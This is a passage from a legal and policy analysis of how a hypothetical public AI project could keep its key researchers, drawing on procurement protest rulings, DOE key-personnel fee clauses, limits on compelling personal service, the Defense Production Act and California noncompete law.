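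The dispute remains unsettled. In *Golden IT*, the court acknowledged a 2018 ruling in which one of its own judges appeared to endorse GAO's rule. The law firm Wiley suggested in *COFC Decision Disagrees with GAO on Whether Contractors Must Notify Agencies* (2022) that settling the dispute might take a decision by the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from that court. The lawyer Joseph Petrillo told Federal News Network that GAO does not consider itself bound by a single judge of the lower court.

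Bidders face an awkward choice because a protest could go to either place. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm, says that if the award is close, the contracting officer is unlikely to accept a substitute and may disqualify the bidder. The National Law Review attributes this to GAO's rule, because rejecting one proposal is easier than reopening talks with every remaining bidder, which is slow and expensive.

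### What counts as knowing

GAO's duty to report depends on "actual knowledge." This has become a demanding test for anyone who wants to overturn an award.

In GAO's *FYI- For Your Information, Inc* (2025), a company bidding for staffing work at the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) named a program manager who had agreed in writing to take the job if it won. Sixteen days after the bid, he wrote that he had accepted another job because his family needed stability, but that he was not ruling out the DEA job. When the company won in July, it sent him a firm offer, and he accepted the next day. GAO found that the company had never lost him and so had nothing to report.

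In GAO's *Regency Technologies* (2026), the protester cited LinkedIn profiles indicating that two people the winner had named for compliance work had changed jobs in February and March 2025, before the winner received the contract that September. Both had worked for a subcontractor. GAO denied the protest because nobody had shown that the winner knew about the job changes. It added that taking a new position does not necessarily make a person unavailable.

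A protest can succeed if the firm clearly knew that a key person was no longer available and did not tell the agency. In 2021 GAO upheld a protest on those grounds against an order that the Labor Department had given to the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. When it is less clear whether the person is still available, the outcome depends on their exact words. In one case, which GAO described as "a close call", the candidate had said he would be pursuing another offer, and GAO considered this too indefinite to count as a withdrawal.

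The test favors poorly informed bidders. Crowell & Moring's *GAO Finds Key Person "Unavailable" Despite Still Being Employed* notes that companies already doing the work are at a disadvantage because they can't avoid learning that their people are leaving. A frontier lab would be in a similar position, since most of the people it named would be its own employees and would hand their resignations to its managers. A rival that named researchers it hoped to recruit might not learn that they had become unavailable until after the award.

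A public project should write a duty to report departures into its request for proposals rather than rely on the rule of either GAO or the Court of Federal Claims to keep it informed. The court accepted that the extent of a person's commitment depends on what the request requires, and it faulted GAO for imposing a duty that the request had left out. DLA Piper (2022) likewise thought that *Golden IT* might not apply where an agency had demanded updates or letters of commitment. The KPMG ruling has since weakened that view on letters, because the NRO had demanded them and Smith still found no duty to report. An explicit demand for updates is therefore safer than a demand for letters.

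A project that isn't bound by US procurement law could let bidders replace a key person before the award under the same procedure that applies afterward. The procurement specialist Vernon Edwards, whom the court quoted with approval, complained that GAO requires bidders to report the loss of a key person but gives agencies no simple way to accept a replacement.

### Changes to the rules since 2025

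George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) calls the current overhaul of US procurement rules the most comprehensive rewrite in over 40 years and lists greater discretion for contracting officers among the main changes. According to PubKGroup, the revised part on negotiated contracts renames "discussions" with bidders as "negotiations" and widens the scope for clarifying a proposal. These changes might make officers more willing to talk to a bidder who has lost a key person, but they don't appear to alter the duty to report the loss.

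Congress has also directed the Defense Department to penalize some baseless protests. According to Wiley's *FY2026 NDAA Aims to Bolster Commercial Acquisition Reduce Bid Protests*, the 2026 defense act calls for a penalty on certain existing contractors that keep working while their protests are pending. If GAO dismisses such a protest as baseless, the contractor can forfeit up to 5% of its payments for that work. The penalty applies to protests in general and does not change the test for key personnel.

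GAO was still applying that test in February 2026. However, the competitions behind the FYI and Regency decisions had both begun by May 2025, only weeks into the overhaul, so neither decision shows how GAO will treat a bid under the new text.

### What a letter of commitment proves

Agencies can require letters of commitment from the people a bidder names. Perrone's *GAO Upholds Key Personnel Requirements in Oready Protest* reports that in December 2025 GAO let the Bureau of Indian Education require résumés and commitment letters from companies bidding to provide occupational therapy at a school in New Mexico. If agencies can require this for part-time therapists, a public project could presumably require it for the people who train its models.

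Such a letter is evidence of what the person intended on the day they signed it. It makes it harder for a lab to propose researchers without asking them, and gives an honest lab proof that it had a reasonable basis for naming them.

But a letter is weak evidence of where the person will be six months later. In June 2025 GAO considered the case of Sancorp, a bidder whose proposed key person had resigned without withdrawing his letter. PubKGroup's *When Your Key Person Keys Out* reported that Sancorp still had to tell the agency about the resignation. LexBlog, discussing a GAO decision from the same month, warned contractors that a letter signed before the bid does not create a permanent presumption that the employee remains available.

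A letter of intent is also not exclusive unless it says so. Mr. H signed one for KPMG and another for Deloitte, for different jobs on the same NRO contract. Deloitte's letter stated his "intent to work" on the contract if Deloitte won. He could have signed both sincerely, since only one firm was going to win.

Two labs competing for the San Francisco project could do the same with a well-known researcher, and the project might give both of them credit for the same person. It could prevent this by asking each researcher whether they have signed for anyone else, and asking again in the week before the award. The project would learn who was willing to start, but these statements would not oblige anyone to stay for three years.

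## What does the contractor lose when a key person leaves?

The Department of Energy's standard clause requires approval for a change of key people but sets no financial penalty for one. Some of the department's contracts add a penalty. At the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, Savannah River Mission Completion treats radioactive liquid waste from the making of Cold War nuclear weapons. The company's contract, *Savannah River Site Integrated Mission Completion*, names six key people, all managers. Clause H.43 lets the contracting officer cut the company's fee when one of them changes.

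### A price for each person

Under H.43, the officer may permanently reduce the fee by $1,000,000 if the contractor removes, replaces or diverts its program manager within three years of that person taking the post. For any of the other five key personnel, the reduction is $500,000. The officer may reduce the fee even after approving the change, so a contractor that asks permission and arranges an orderly handover can still lose the money.

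A vacancy also puts the fee at risk. The contractor has 30 days to fill the post after the officer approves a change. Because the period starts at approval, a contractor that loses someone and proposes no successor could argue that the 30 days never began.

H.43 requires key people to work full time in their posts, which would stop a lab from assigning its training lead to other work two days a week. It also requires 60 days' written notice of any change, which a contractor can't give if the employee quits on two weeks' notice.

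The officer "may" make these cuts but doesn't have to. The contractor can ask in writing for a waiver of all or part of the reduction, but the officer alone decides. The text of the clause doesn't show how often officers reduce fees or grant waivers.

The contract began on February 27, 2022, according to *A New Day at Savannah River* (Olson, 2022), a presentation by program manager Dave Olson. Georgia CEO's *New President Named for Savannah River Mission Completion* (2025) reported that Olson would retire on June 6, 2025, about 14 weeks after the three-year window closed. The date alone is not evidence that the clause kept him in the job.

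Olson's successor was Thomas Burns, whom the contract had named as engineering manager. If Olson had left a year earlier, promoting Burns could have put $1.5 million at risk, with $1 million for the program manager's post and $500,000 for the engineering post, because H.43 counts moving a key person between posts as a change. This is bad for a research team because the best replacement for a training lead may well be a deputy who is also on the key-personnel list, and the clause makes promoting that deputy more expensive than hiring an outsider.

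### Whether a resignation counts

H.43 allows no permanent cut for a change "Beyond the Contractor's Control", which it defines as an event the contractor "lacked legal authority or ability to prevent." A death clearly qualifies, and a transfer to the company's other business clearly does not. A resignation, the main risk for an AI project, might or might not qualify.

The San Francisco lab would argue that the exception applies if it lacked either the authority or the ability to keep a researcher. Its researchers are at-will employees, so it has no legal authority to forbid them to leave, and on this reading it doesn't matter whether it could have persuaded them to stay. The exception would then cover every genuine resignation.

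The government would instead read the same words to mean that the lab must have lacked both authority and ability, just as someone who "lacked food or water" usually had neither. The lab may well have had the ability, since it could have matched the rival's offer or fixed the researcher's complaint. The exception would then protect the lab when a researcher dies or falls ill, but not when one leaves for better pay.

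The lab's reading seems stronger for an ordinary resignation. On the government's reading, money could prevent nearly any departure to a rival, and the officer would have to decide how much the lab should have offered. Courts also tend to interpret an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it, which here is the government. But a contractor can lose that advantage if it signs without asking about an obvious ambiguity. The lab's case is also weaker if it helped cause the resignation, for example by taking away the researcher's computing budget.

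A project could avoid the argument by stating in the clause whether a resignation counts.

### How other Energy Department contracts differ

The Department of Energy (DOE)'s *Idaho Cleanup Project (ICP) Section H* has nearly the same text as H.43, including the exception. DOE's *Contract No. 89243525CCR000073* (2025), for running the government's emergency crude oil stockpile, has no such exception. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, proposed another approach in *Request for Proposal No. 89233228RNA000004*, which invited bids to manage the Savannah River Site.

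| Contract | What the contractor may lose | Window | Does the officer's approval prevent the loss? | Exception for events outside the contractor's control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Savannah River clean-up | $1,000,000 for the program manager; $500,000 for others | Three years | No | Yes |
| Idaho clean-up | $1,000,000 for the program manager; up to $500,000 for others | Three years | No | Yes |
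| Petroleum reserve | $600,000 for any key person | Two years | No | No |
| Savannah River management (proposed) | Three years of reimbursed salary, plus relocation and related costs | Three years | Yes | Yes |

Under the petroleum contract, the contractor could lose $600,000 if a key person died, unless the officer waived the cut. A resignation might not trigger the cut right away, because the clause applies when someone is "removed, replaced, or diverted", and a contractor could say that it has replaced nobody until a successor starts. The clause sets no limit on vacancies, so this reading would reward the contractor for leaving the post empty.

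NNSA's formula ties the loss to the person's pay. If the government reimbursed the lab $500,000 a year for a researcher, the lab would forfeit $1.5 million plus the related costs when that researcher left. But the formula counts only what the government reimburses, and the NNSA request caps that amount. The lab would therefore forfeit no more for losing a researcher who earned several times the cap, mostly in shares, than for losing one who earned exactly the cap.

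### Three departures in San Francisco

Suppose the San Francisco contract copies H.43, with the $1,000,000 figure for the training lead and $500,000 for each of the other eleven. The contract lasts three years, so every departure during its term falls within the window.

In the eighth month, the lab moves the training lead to its commercial model with the officer's approval. A second researcher later resigns to join a rival, and the lab finds a successor. A third becomes too ill to work. The officer approves a replacement, but that person needs 60 days to arrive, which is 30 days too long.

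| Event | On Savannah River's terms | On the petroleum reserve's terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training lead diverted | $1,000,000 | $600,000 |
| Second researcher resigns, and a successor starts | $0 or $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Third researcher falls ill; post vacant for 60 days | $0 or $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Total before any waiver | $1,000,000 to $2,000,000 | $1,800,000 |

Under H.43, the lab would argue that the illness was beyond its control and that the exception covers everything that followed. The officer would argue that the lab could have found someone who was available sooner. Either way, the amount does not grow with time, so once the post has been empty for 31 days, the clause gives the lab no further reason to fill it quickly.

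The full $2 million is only 4% of one year's fee. If all twelve researchers left and every cut applied, the lab would lose $6.5 million, a little over 4% of its three-year fee, even though the project might by then have no team worth paying for.

The same sums matter more to a smaller contractor. The petroleum contract's fee for fiscal year 2026 is up to about $9.3 million, so a $600,000 cut would be 6.5% of it. The same percentage of the San Francisco lab's annual fee would be about $3.2 million per person.

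### How much reason to keep someone?

Economic reasoning puts an upper limit on how much a fee cut can help retain a researcher. Let V be what the lab would lose if a particular researcher left, including delayed products and hiring costs but excluding any penalty under the clause. If the researcher would stay only with a retention payment, the lab should be willing to pay up to V.

If the clause adds a penalty F that applies with probability p, a departure costs the lab V + pF on average. The most the lab should pay to keep the person therefore rises from V to V + pF.

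In practice the clause adds less, because a payment alone rarely determines whether someone stays. If a bonus lowers the chance of leaving from 60% to 20%, it prevents a departure four times in ten. The bonus is then worth 0.4 × (V + pF) to the lab, of which the clause accounts for only 0.4pF.

If the penalty is $500,000 and the lab sees a one-in-four chance that it will apply after arguments about the exception and a waiver, the clause adds at most $125,000 to what the lab would pay to keep the researcher, or $50,000 if the bonus works as in the example. A rival's offer can exceed the lab's by far more than that. If the lab is confident that a resignation falls within the exception, the chance of a penalty is close to zero and the clause gives the lab almost no extra reason to pay.

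The lab may also worry about its reputation with the government, but that worry would exist without a fee cut, so it belongs in V. The limit also applies only to the lab's own money. If the project treats retention bonuses as an allowable cost, the project pays to keep its researchers, largely regardless of the penalty. NNSA's request rules this out because it makes bonuses for key people non-reimbursable.

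For a diversion, p can be close to one because the lab clearly chose to move the researcher. But a $1 million charge won't stop the transfer if the training lead would earn the lab an extra $30 million by working on a commercial model. The officer's power to refuse approval matters much more than the charge.

### Could the project simply raise the sum?

The lab would pay another $5 million for a researcher only if F were at least $20 million, given a one-in-four chance that the penalty applies. A penalty of that size for one departure is 40% of a year's fee.

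The lab would include this risk in its price. If it expected two such departures over the three years, it would expect to lose $10 million and would want at least that much added to its fee. The penalty would still affect the lab's behavior after signing, but the project would have paid for it in advance.

Courts may also refuse to enforce a very large sum. US courts generally enforce an agreed payment for breach if it was a reasonable forecast, when the contract was made, of harm that would be hard to measure. They reject a payment meant to punish. In *Priebe & Sons v. United States* (1947), the Supreme Court refused to enforce a charge against a supplier of dried eggs that had missed an inspection deadline. The eggs were ready when the government wanted them shipped, so the late inspection could not have harmed it.

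Section 1671 of California's Civil Code generally requires a party challenging a term fixing damages in advance in a business contract to prove that the term was unreasonable when the contract was made. English law gives the parties more freedom. Since *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), English courts have asked whether the sum is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the promise kept. A government's interest in keeping a team together could well count as legitimate.

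A $500,000 charge would be fairly easy to defend in San Francisco. The project spends $400 million a year on the lab's costs, so if a departure wasted a tenth of that spending for two months, the harm would be about $6.7 million. A $20 million charge would need much better evidence, particularly if it were the same whether the person left in the third month or the thirtieth. A charge that fell as the work neared completion would be a more believable forecast of the harm.

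H.43's cuts can apply even when the officer has approved the change, so the contractor may have broken no promise. The government could argue that the rule against penalties does not apply because the cut is part of the price rather than damages for breach. The contractor would answer that a court should judge the term by its effect.

### Measuring the harm afterward

The NRC's *Key personnel* clause does not set in advance how much the contractor loses. If the contracting officer finds the contractor at fault for losing a key person, the officer may reduce the price or fixed fee to compensate the government for the resulting delay, loss or damage. Under this clause, the $6.7 million of wasted spending could lead to a much larger reduction than H.43 allows.

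The officer would have to establish both the fault and the amount. The lab is clearly at fault if it moves the training lead to a commercial product without approval, but if the lead resigns, the parties would again argue about whether the lab should have offered more. The amount may be even harder to establish, because the officer would have to compare the lab's next model with the one it would have built if the lead had stayed.

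The NRC's contracting officer can end the contract if a suitable replacement is not reasonably forthcoming in time, or if the loss of effort is large enough to impair successful completion of the work. The termination can be for default, which means the contractor is at fault, or for the government's convenience, which does not. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government generally still pays the allowable costs of work already done, even after a default. The contractor would lose fee and future work, and a default would damage its record.

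Termination would probably hurt the project more than the lab. If the training lead left in the eighth month and the contracting officer ended the contract, the project would also lose the other eleven researchers, whom the lab could move to its own products the next day. The threat of termination is credible only when another lab could take over, or when the departures have left the project with little to lose.

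### What penalties encourage labs to do

A lab that is charged for each key person it loses has a reason to list people it could easily replace or doesn't want to move. DOE has good reasons to care who manages a nuclear site, so the all-manager list at Savannah River doesn't prove that this happens. An AI project could guard against such listing only if its own technical staff knew the lab well enough to propose names.

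The charge also makes it expensive to replace someone who is bad at the job. Under the copied H.43 terms, replacing the training lead could cost the lab $1 million at any point in the three years, so the lab might tolerate poor work to protect its fee. NNSA's request reduces this risk by exempting removals under its rules on employees' competency and conduct, while the Savannah River contractor would have to ask for a waiver and might not get one.

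The exception for resignations can make matters worse when a researcher asks to join the lab's commercial team. If the lab agrees, it has diverted a key person and may lose $500,000. If it refuses and the researcher leaves for a rival, the lab can say the resignation was beyond its control and avoid the cut. The project would do better to promise in advance to waive the cut for transfers that the researcher requests and the officer approves.

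## Can a researcher be compelled to keep working?

A departing researcher loses no money when the lab's fee is cut. A researcher employed at will also breaks no promise by quitting, so a court has nothing to enforce. Suppose instead that the San Francisco lab has signed its training lead to a three-year contract, and the lead quits for a rival in the eighth month. The lab can sue for breach of contract and might win damages, but no American or British court would order the lead back to work.

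### Why courts award money instead

Specific performance is a court order to keep a promise rather than pay for breaking it. Courts grant such orders mainly where money can't buy a substitute, as with a particular piece of land. Anglo-American law has a flat rule against ordering anyone to perform personal services, even someone as hard to replace as a star researcher. *The Case for Specific Performance of Personal Service Contracts* (Krawiec and Oman, 2025) traces the rule to English judges of the early nineteenth century.

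Those judges refused mostly for the practical reason that they could not monitor the work. An influential 1932 summary of American contract law added that it was undesirable to keep people together after "confidence and loyalty are gone." Arguments from liberty came later. A standard treatise, which Krawiec and Oman quote, now gives as one reason for the rule that "we insist upon liberty even at the expense of broken promises."

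Supervising compelled work is especially hard in AI research. A judge could check whether a training lead was at a desk, but not whether the lead had noticed a flaw in the next training run and kept quiet about it. The lab also might not want a resentful person in that job.

Krawiec and Oman think the flat rule against compelling work is a mistake. They would let courts order people to work for up to a year if the contract expressly allowed it, damages were inadequate, and the two sides had roughly equal bargaining power. A training lead with a good lawyer would fit this description well. They answer the objection that courts cannot easily supervise such work by arguing that judges already assess the quality of work when they calculate damages, can appoint an expert at the parties' expense, and regularly order employers to take back workers they wrongly fired.

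The comparison with wrongly fired workers is weak, because those workers want their jobs back. The professors' best examples of measurable work come from professional sport, where a half-hearted season would show in a player's statistics, but nobody has comparable statistics for research judgment.

A multinational project could not avoid the rule against compelled work by choosing English or German law. A 1992 British statute bars courts from compelling an employee to work, and German civil procedure does not allow coercive penalties for refusing to perform services under an employment contract.

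Damages are a poor substitute because the lab must prove its loss with reasonable certainty. In 1932 an Illinois court refused to award a promoter the profits he claimed to have lost when the boxer Jack Dempsey backed out of a fight. The lab would have to show what its next model would have earned with the lead in charge. It could more easily prove the cost of recruiting a successor, but that cost is a small part of the harm.

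### The singer who could not sing elsewhere

The soprano Johanna Wagner agreed to sing at Her Majesty's Theatre in London two nights a week for three months from April 1, 1852, and to sing nowhere else during that time. Frederick Gye, who ran the theater at Covent Garden, offered her more money to sing for him. Benjamin Lumley, who ran Her Majesty's, went to court.

In *Lumley v Wagner*, the Lord Chancellor, Lord St Leonards, admitted that he had no means of making Wagner sing. But she had also promised not to sing elsewhere, and he enforced that promise with an order barring her from performing at other theaters, which lawyers call a negative injunction. He said openly that this might lead her to keep the rest of her bargain.

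Lumley also sued Gye, and in 1853 another court held that someone who induces a person to break a contract can owe damages to the other party. A rival that poaches a researcher during a fixed term therefore takes a legal risk that it largely avoids when it hires an at-will employee.

A negative injunction can come close to an order to work, and judges have disagreed about how close it may come. In 1936 an English court barred the film star Bette Davis from working for studios other than Warner Bros., and she went back to Warner. In 1964 Paramount won a similar order against her in California, but an appeals court reversed it because, as Krawiec and Oman recount, the order's real purpose was to push her into performing immediately. A lab seeking an injunction would therefore have to argue that it wanted to keep its head of training from working for a rival, even if it mainly hoped to get that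 person back.

### Criminal penalties for quitting

The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, adopted in 1865, bans slavery and "involuntary servitude" except as punishment for a crime. Southern states tried to use that exception by making it a crime to leave certain jobs.

In December 1907 Alonzo Bailey, a Black farm worker in Alabama, agreed to work for a year at $12 a month. He took a $15 advance, which his employer would recover by paying him only $10.75 a month. He left in early February without repaying the money. Alabama law treated this as evidence that he had intended fraud from the start, and the state's courts would not let him testify about his unspoken intentions. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to a $30 fine and costs, or 136 days of hard labor if he didn't pay.

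In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the Alabama law. It said that a worker who breaks a contract is exposed to "liability for the loss due to the breach, but not to enforced labor." Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented. According to Justia's *Peonage*, he thought the Thirteenth Amendment left states free to make breach of contract a crime.

Florida had a similar law, which the court struck down by seven votes to two in *Pollock v. Williams* (1944). The worker had taken a $5 advance and failed to do the work. His sentence was a $100 fine, or 60 days in jail if he couldn't pay. Because he had pleaded guilty, Florida could say it hadn't needed the law's presumption of fraud to convict him, but the court thought the presumption tainted the whole law.

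Pope (2010), in *Contract, Race, and Freedom of Labor in the Constitutional Law*, bases a general theory of workers' rights on the *Pollock* opinion. Under this theory, workers need enough "power below" to give employers an "incentive above" to avoid harsh conditions. This applies to well-paid researchers too. If the twelve in San Francisco could not leave, the lab would have less reason to fix whatever made them want to leave.

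Under *Bailey* and *Pollock*, a state can't jail a researcher for taking a signing bonus and then quitting, though the lab may be able to sue for the money. The Supreme Court has never decided whether a civil court could order someone to work, because American courts don't issue such orders. Krawiec and Oman argue that a short, well-paid contract freely signed is nothing like what the Thirteenth Amendment's framers meant by involuntary servitude.

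An older case partly contradicts them. In 1821 Indiana's highest court freed Mary Clark, a Black woman who had signed a 20-year indenture as a servant, ruling that holding her to it against her will would be involuntary servitude under the state's constitution. Twenty years as a servant is very different from one year at an AI lab. But a judge enforces an order to work by threatening jail for contempt, which looks uncomfortably like the threat Bailey faced.

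### California's rules for exceptional people

In California the constitutional question would probably never arise, because section 3390 of the Civil Code bars courts from specifically enforcing "an obligation to render personal service" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). A federal court quoted in Alexi's *DK Holdings v. Miva, Inc* attributed the rule to the difficulty of supervising "uniquely personal efforts."

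California allows a version of the order against Wagner. Under Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3423*, a court may stop someone from breaking a written contract for services of a "special, unique, unusual, extraordinary, or intellectual character." The services must have a peculiar value that damages can't adequately replace, and the pay must reach certain minimums. An employer can meet these minimums by guaranteeing a small annual sum in the contract, or by paying ten times the cumulative minimum before it asks for the injunction.

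| Contract year in which the lab seeks an injunction | Pay the contract must guarantee for that year | Alternative: total the lab must actually have paid so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | $9,000 | $90,000 |
| Second | $12,000 | $210,000 |
| Third | $15,000 | $360,000 |

The guaranteed minimum stays at $15,000 through the seventh year, but from the fourth year the employer must also have paid an extra $15,000 or $30,000 a year. Frontier labs would easily meet all of these minimums, but they have mattered in the music business. The singer Anita Baker's contract with Beverly Glen, a small record label, did not guarantee her the $6,000 a year that the law then required, so the label could not stop her from leaving for Warner. The label tried to stop Warner from employing her instead, and the court refused that too, according to Casebriefs' summary of the 1986 case.

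California also limits such a contract to seven years from the start of service, under *Labor Code section 2855* (Public.Law). The actress Olivia de Havilland tested this limit. She had signed with Warner Bros. in 1936 for one year, with options that let the studio extend the term to seven. When she refused several roles she thought unsuitable, the studio suspended her without pay each time and added the suspensions, about 25 weeks in all, to the end of her contract.

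In *De Haviland v. Warner Bros. Pictures, Inc* (FindLaw), the appeals court ruled in 1944 that the seven-year contract limit meant seven calendar years, so de Havilland had been free since May 5, 1943. The court added that employees cannot waive the limit, because otherwise anyone who signed a ten-year contract would have waived it by signing. The judges also thought that people who became more skilled should have a reasonable chance to move to better work.

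The San Francisco project needs only three years, well within the seven-year limit. If a lab kept signing new contracts to extend the term, the researcher might argue that the seven years began with the first one.

### A fixed term for the training lead

The lab could probably write a contract that qualifies for the injunction. It would need a written three-year term, a promise by the lead to work for nobody else during that term, and a guaranteed salary. Proving that the lead was irreplaceable would be harder, partly because the key-personnel clause requires the lab to offer the contracting officer an equally qualified substitute. The lead's lawyer could then show the judge the lab's letter proposing that substitute, as evidence that the lab had found an adequate replacement.

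A fixed-term contract might also limit recruiting by rivals. Netflix recruited employees who were under fixed-term contracts with the film studio Fox, and in 2021 a California appeals court upheld an order barring it from soliciting such employees. Netflix had argued that the contracts violated California's policies on personal service and competition, according to the trial ruling in Loeb's *Fox v. Netflix*, but the court disagreed. Bloomberg Law's *Individual Employment Rights/Unfair Competition (Cal. Ct. App., 2d Dist.)* (2021) reported that even if Fox's option to extend the contracts by two years was improper, the court could remove it and leave the rest in force.

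Mintz's *California Court Deals Blow to Employee Mobility* (2021) advised employers to consider the case's unusual facts before relying on it. The decision is also unpublished, so lawyers generally can't cite it as precedent in California. The order restricted Netflix's recruiting but didn't require anyone to stay at Fox. A similar order would not have stopped colleagues Dean, Ghemawat, Vinyals and Le from leaving to found their own company.

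An injunction against the lead personally would cover a startup as well, but the lead could respond by not working at all. The basketball player Rick Barry did this in 1967. He signed with Oakland while still under contract to the San Francisco Warriors, a court barred him from playing for Oakland, and he sat out the season. A trial court found that the Warriors took $346,000 in gate receipts and would have taken about $750,000 if he had played for them, but it awarded them no damages.

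An injunction can still make it cheaper to persuade someone to stay. Without one, the lab must offer the lead about as much as they would give up by staying, including the rival's higher pay. With one, the lab can subtract what the lead would lose by sitting out the rest of the term. If staying would cost the lead $10 million and sitting out would cost $6 million, the necessary offer falls from about $10 million to $4 million. If sitting out would cost more than staying, the lead should be willing to stay for no extra pay.

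Krawiec and Oman reach a result less favorable to the employer in a simplified version of Barry's case. Playing costs him $500 and sitting out costs him $300, and they say his team would have to pay at least $500 to get him back. But $200 should be enough, because he loses $300 anyway if he refuses. The injunction is therefore worth more to an employer than their example suggests, at least when the two sides can bargain and neither is too angry to accept a deal.

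The lab would pay for this advantage in advance, because researchers would want higher pay in return for giving up the freedom to leave. If the twelve researchers each earned $2 million a year and wanted 20% more to sign, the lab would pay an extra $4.8 million a year, nearly a tenth of its fee. The project would bear that expense instead if it accepted the extra salary as an allowable cost.

The fixed term also binds the lab. California lets an employer end a fixed-term contract early for willful breach of duty, habitual neglect or continued incapacity, but not because the employer's needs have changed. If AI systems took over a researcher's work in the second year of a three-year contract, the lab could still owe the rest of the salary, less what the researcher earned or could reasonably have earned elsewhere. Krawiec and Oman cite a study of 375 chief executives' contracts at large US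 companies in which three years was the most common fixed term.

Only the lab could ask for the injunction, since the project has no contract with the lead researcher. The project could require the lab to employ researchers on fixed-term contracts and to go to court if a researcher breaks one. The project would then have a reasonable chance of keeping a researcher from joining a rival until the term ended. Whether the lab could restrict the researcher after that depends on noncompete law.

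### The Defense Production Act

A government has powers that an employer lacks. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to increase production for the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service report *The Defense Production Act of 1950* notes that Congress has since widened the Act's definition of national defense to include natural hazards, terrorist attacks and other emergencies. Congress has to renew the Act's main powers periodically, so a project would need to check that they were in force.

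Title I of the act lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defense and perform them before other work. But GovInfo's *Priority in contracts and orders* limits this power to contracts and orders "other than contracts of employment."

The president could therefore order the San Francisco lab to do the project's work before its commercial work. To comply, the lab would have to assign enough capable people, so the order could help prevent diversion. But the order would not bind the researchers themselves. The training lead's agreement with the lab is an employment contract, and an at-will researcher could resign the day after the order arrived.

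Title I also lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities." A government lawyer could argue that researchers' work is a service, and that the employment exception doesn't limit allocation because it appears only in the part about priority. That reading would make the exception nearly pointless and raise the Thirteenth Amendment problem, so a court would be unlikely to accept it.

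The Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had demanded unrestricted military access to the company's model. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either cut ties and declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the act to make it adapt the model to military needs. Accounts of the meeting differed. A person close to the discussion told Michigan Public (2026) that Hegseth had raised the possibility of canceling Anthropic's $200 million defense contract.

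Lawfare judged that Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, and that the legal analysis would depend on exactly what the government demanded. On the day of the deadline, Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) said the Pentagon's planned steps could set off a huge legal fight. The dispute was over what Anthropic's model could do for the military. Even if the government had invoked Title I and won in court, Anthropic's researchers could have quit rather than do the work.

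### Wartime controls on labor

Britain went much further in the Second World War. Under a 1940 emergency law, Ernest Bevin, the minister of labour, could direct almost anyone to almost any job. From March 1941, workers in workplaces he had listed as essential could not quit without an official's permission. Their employers also needed permission to dismiss them, except for serious misconduct, and had to guarantee a minimum wage. From late 1943, the government sent some conscripts, chosen by ballot, to coal mines instead of the armed forces.

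The United States relied more on controlling employers. President Roosevelt created the War Manpower Commission in 1942. Under its local plans, an employer generally could not hire someone from an essential job without a "statement of availability" from that person's previous employer or the public employment service. Workers could quit, but they could not easily start elsewhere. Men of military age also risked losing a draft deferment if they left essential work. In January 1944, Roosevelt asked Congress for a national service law closer to Britain's, but Congress never passed one.

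Unlike a contract, the British controls applied even to workers who had promised nothing, and disobeying them was a crime. They also covered rival employers, so a worker could not leave for a better offer. A government that tried to hold twelve people at one lab while the rest of the industry hired freely would cause the same resentment, but those twelve would have no sense of shared sacrifice.

A wartime government would have more legal room than a private employer to compel work. In 1916 the US Supreme Court allowed Florida to make men work on public roads for a few days a year, treating this as a duty owed to the state. The European Convention on Human Rights bans forced labor but exempts any service required in an emergency that threatens the life or well-being of the community. A three-year AI project in peacetime would be hard to describe as such an emergency.

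### Conscription

In 1918 the Supreme Court held that the military draft was not involuntary servitude. Soldiers are the main exception to the rule against forcing people to work, and Krawiec and Oman note that a soldier who quits early can be sent to a military prison. Congress has also drafted people for their skills. A 1950 law allowed a special call-up of doctors and dentists for the Korean War.

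The United States has drafted nobody since 1973, and drafting AI researchers would require a new act of Congress. A draft would also miss many of the people the project wanted, because frontier labs employ foreign nationals, who would be hard to conscript and could go home.

During the Manhattan Project, the Army assigned drafted soldiers with technical training to Los Alamos, where they did useful work as machinists, technicians and junior scientists. Several of the physicists whom the director, Robert Oppenheimer, most wanted objected to the Army's original plan to make senior physicists officers too. Robert Bacher agreed to come in 1943, but wrote that his letter of acceptance would also serve as his resignation on the day the laboratory became military. The laboratory remained civilian, and Bacher worked there until after the war.

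## Can a researcher be barred by contract from joining a rival?

In California, a contract can almost never stop a researcher from joining a rival once the job has ended. The state's courts will not hold a researcher to a noncompete, apart from injunctions during an unexpired fixed term. The San Francisco lab's training lead could resign on Friday and start at a competitor on Monday, even after signing a one-year noncompete. A researcher of the same rank in London might have to spend that year at home on full pay.

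### California's rule

A California rule dating from 1872, now section 16600 of the Business and Professions Code, voids any contract to the extent that it restrains someone from "engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind."

The leading case concerned an accountant. Arthur Andersen hired Raymond Edwards as a tax manager in Los Angeles in 1997 and required him to sign a noncompete to get the job. For 18 months after leaving, he could not do similar work for clients he had recently served, though he could work for anyone else. When Andersen collapsed in 2002, the bank HSBC was buying part of its tax practice and offered to hire Edwards if he gave up his legal claims against Andersen. He refused. According to Proskauer's *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (2008), Andersen then fired him and withheld his severance pay, and HSBC withdrew its offer.

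In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (2008), Andersen argued that its noncompete was acceptable because it left Edwards plenty of other work. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had accepted "narrow restraints" of this kind. The Supreme Court of California rejected that exception and held that section 16600 prohibits employee noncompetes unless a statute specifically allows them. So the San Francisco lab could not save its noncompete by limiting it to two named competitors or to the training of large models.

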